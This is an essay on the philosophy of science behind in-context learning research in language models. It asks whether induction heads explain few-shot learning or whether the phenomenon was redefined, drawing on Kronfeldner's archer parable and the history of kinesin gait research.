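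Some of the other evidence does meet his criterion. If verbatim repetition and task identification were one phenomenon, the conditions that produce one should produce the other. But models trained with HAPAX were much worse at repeating random strings and about as good as usual at abstractive tasks. Under ordinary training, the two abilities appeared at different times. These results concern when each ability occurs, so they would count against a single description even without evidence about the models' internals. Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels also count against it. A model that only copied the labels paired with similar inputs in the prompt should do badly when those labels are random, but on most of their datasets accuracy fell only a little.

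The evidence for the finer divisions is weaker. When a sequence has appeared only once before, repeating it is the same as estimating from a single case, so the first two rows of the table overlap. D'Angelo and colleagues' soft-matching circuit also covers both, with strict copying as one extreme. Circuit evidence alone doesn't prove whether two behaviours are one phenomenon or two, but here the behaviours themselves are hard to separate. In translation, by contrast, a single correct answer can involve two of the four phenomena, because it requires a meaning from one place and a target language from another.

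Splitting also has no clear stopping point. Models use partly different heads to identify a task from examples and from instructions, and the antonym task has very different function vectors in multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. If every such difference counted, "in-context learning" would become a long list of prompt formats. Colaço's criterion helps to some extent, because it is based on differences in behaviour rather than in vectors. But behaviours also differ in many small ways, and researchers have to decide which differences matter for their purposes.

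The most useful test of the split would be experiments that change one condition at a time. For instance, the same question could appear with the answer present or absent in the prompt, with one earlier match or twenty, and with real words or nonsense. If each change affected only one ability, across many models, the split would be well founded. HAPAX is currently the best evidence of this type, though only for fairly small models.

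### A target painted around the arrow

The least charitable reading is that the researchers had a mechanism they understood and chose a phenomenon it could explain. In *Reconstituting Phenomena*, Kronfeldner illustrates this with a Jewish parable. A king looking for a good archer finds a field of targets, each with an arrow in the exact centre. The archer explains that he shoots first and paints the target afterwards. Kronfeldner thinks scientists often do something similar, keeping a preferred cause and adjusting what it is supposed to explain.

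One way of doing this is to move from explaining a trait to explaining a *difference* in that trait. Her example is human height, which depends on both genes and nutrition. Suppose that better food raises the average height of men from 166 to 176 cm and that of women from 154 to 164 cm. Food has added 10 cm to everyone, but the difference between men and women is 12 cm before and after. If *g* stands for the genetic contribution and *n* for the nutritional one, then

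$$(g_{\text{men}} + n) - (g_{\text{women}} + n) = g_{\text{men}} - g_{\text{women}}$$

Nutrition drops out. A geneticist can truthfully say that the difference is due to genes, and a careless reader may conclude that height is. (Kronfeldner stresses that this is an idealized case. If food affected men and women differently, it wouldn't cancel.)

Subtracting the loss at one point in a text from the loss at another largely cancels the contribution of FV heads, which mattered about equally throughout a text in Kapl and colleagues' ablations. It doesn't cancel the contribution of induction heads, which mattered more later in the text. A measure based on the difference therefore favours induction heads before anyone runs an ablation. This is probably the best argument that in-context learning was redefined, because it doesn't depend on what anyone intended.

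The third reading is much harder to support as an account of how the paper came about. The target had existed since 2020, and nobody knew about FV heads in 2022, so the researchers can't have picked a measure to hide them. Unlike the archer, they also tested predictions that could have failed. If the one-layer models with smeared keys had shown no improvement on later tokens, or if the ablations had left the token-loss difference unchanged, the results would have counted against the hypothesis. Kronfeldner criticizes changing the target *implicitly*, whereas Olsson and colleagues announced their choice and gave reasons for it.

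Evidence about how the team chose its measure could change this assessment. It would look bad if they had tried few-shot accuracy first, found no jump at the bump and then switched to loss. The contributions statement mentions many rounds of experiments that were left out of the paper, but this is true of most research and isn't evidence either way.

The reading fits some later restatements of the hypothesis better, because they make an unannounced change to what is being explained. But the change is in the other direction, from the measure that induction heads explain fairly well to the ability that they explain less well.

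### Telling the two apart

When researchers change how they describe something, they may have discovered something new or only found a more convenient description, and it's often impossible to tell which from the history alone. Research on kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells, is a useful comparison because the change in description there had little to do with finding a mechanism.

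In the 1990s, most biologists agreed that kinesin walks "hand over hand", meaning that its two heads coordinate and at least one always stays attached to the fibre. An "inchworm" gait, in which the same head is always in front, also fit this description. In 2002, researchers realized that the possible gaits also differed in whether each step should twist the fibre, which they could test by adapting an existing experiment. They saw no twisting and briefly favoured the inchworm gait. Experiments over the next two years showed that the heads take turns in front and that alternate steps differ slightly. Biologists kept the term "hand over hand", but it no longer included the inchworm gait.

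The new description of kinesin was better because it separated possibilities that the old one had combined, and because the favoured view could fail under it, as it did for a while. The token-loss difference has only the second advantage. It can be measured without knowing anything about attention heads, and induction heads could have turned out to have no effect on it. But it combines uses of context that few-shot tests had already distinguished. A model that gets better at repeating names could have the same score as one that gets better at following a document's argument.

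The result should also hold when arbitrary parts of its description change. The pattern that Olsson and colleagues found holds when the token positions change, but not when Şahin and colleagues remove the tokens that an earlier pair predicts. This failure counts against treating the score as a measure of a general ability to use context.

Researchers who redefine a phenomenon still need to explain the cases that made it interesting. Geneticists who moved from traits to enzymes still had to explain how enzymes contribute to traits. Similarly, researchers who move from few-shot learning to the token-loss difference need to explain how that difference contributes to few-shot learning. The 2022 paper began to do this by proposing approximate matching, which researchers can test against few-shot results whatever they call the loss measure.
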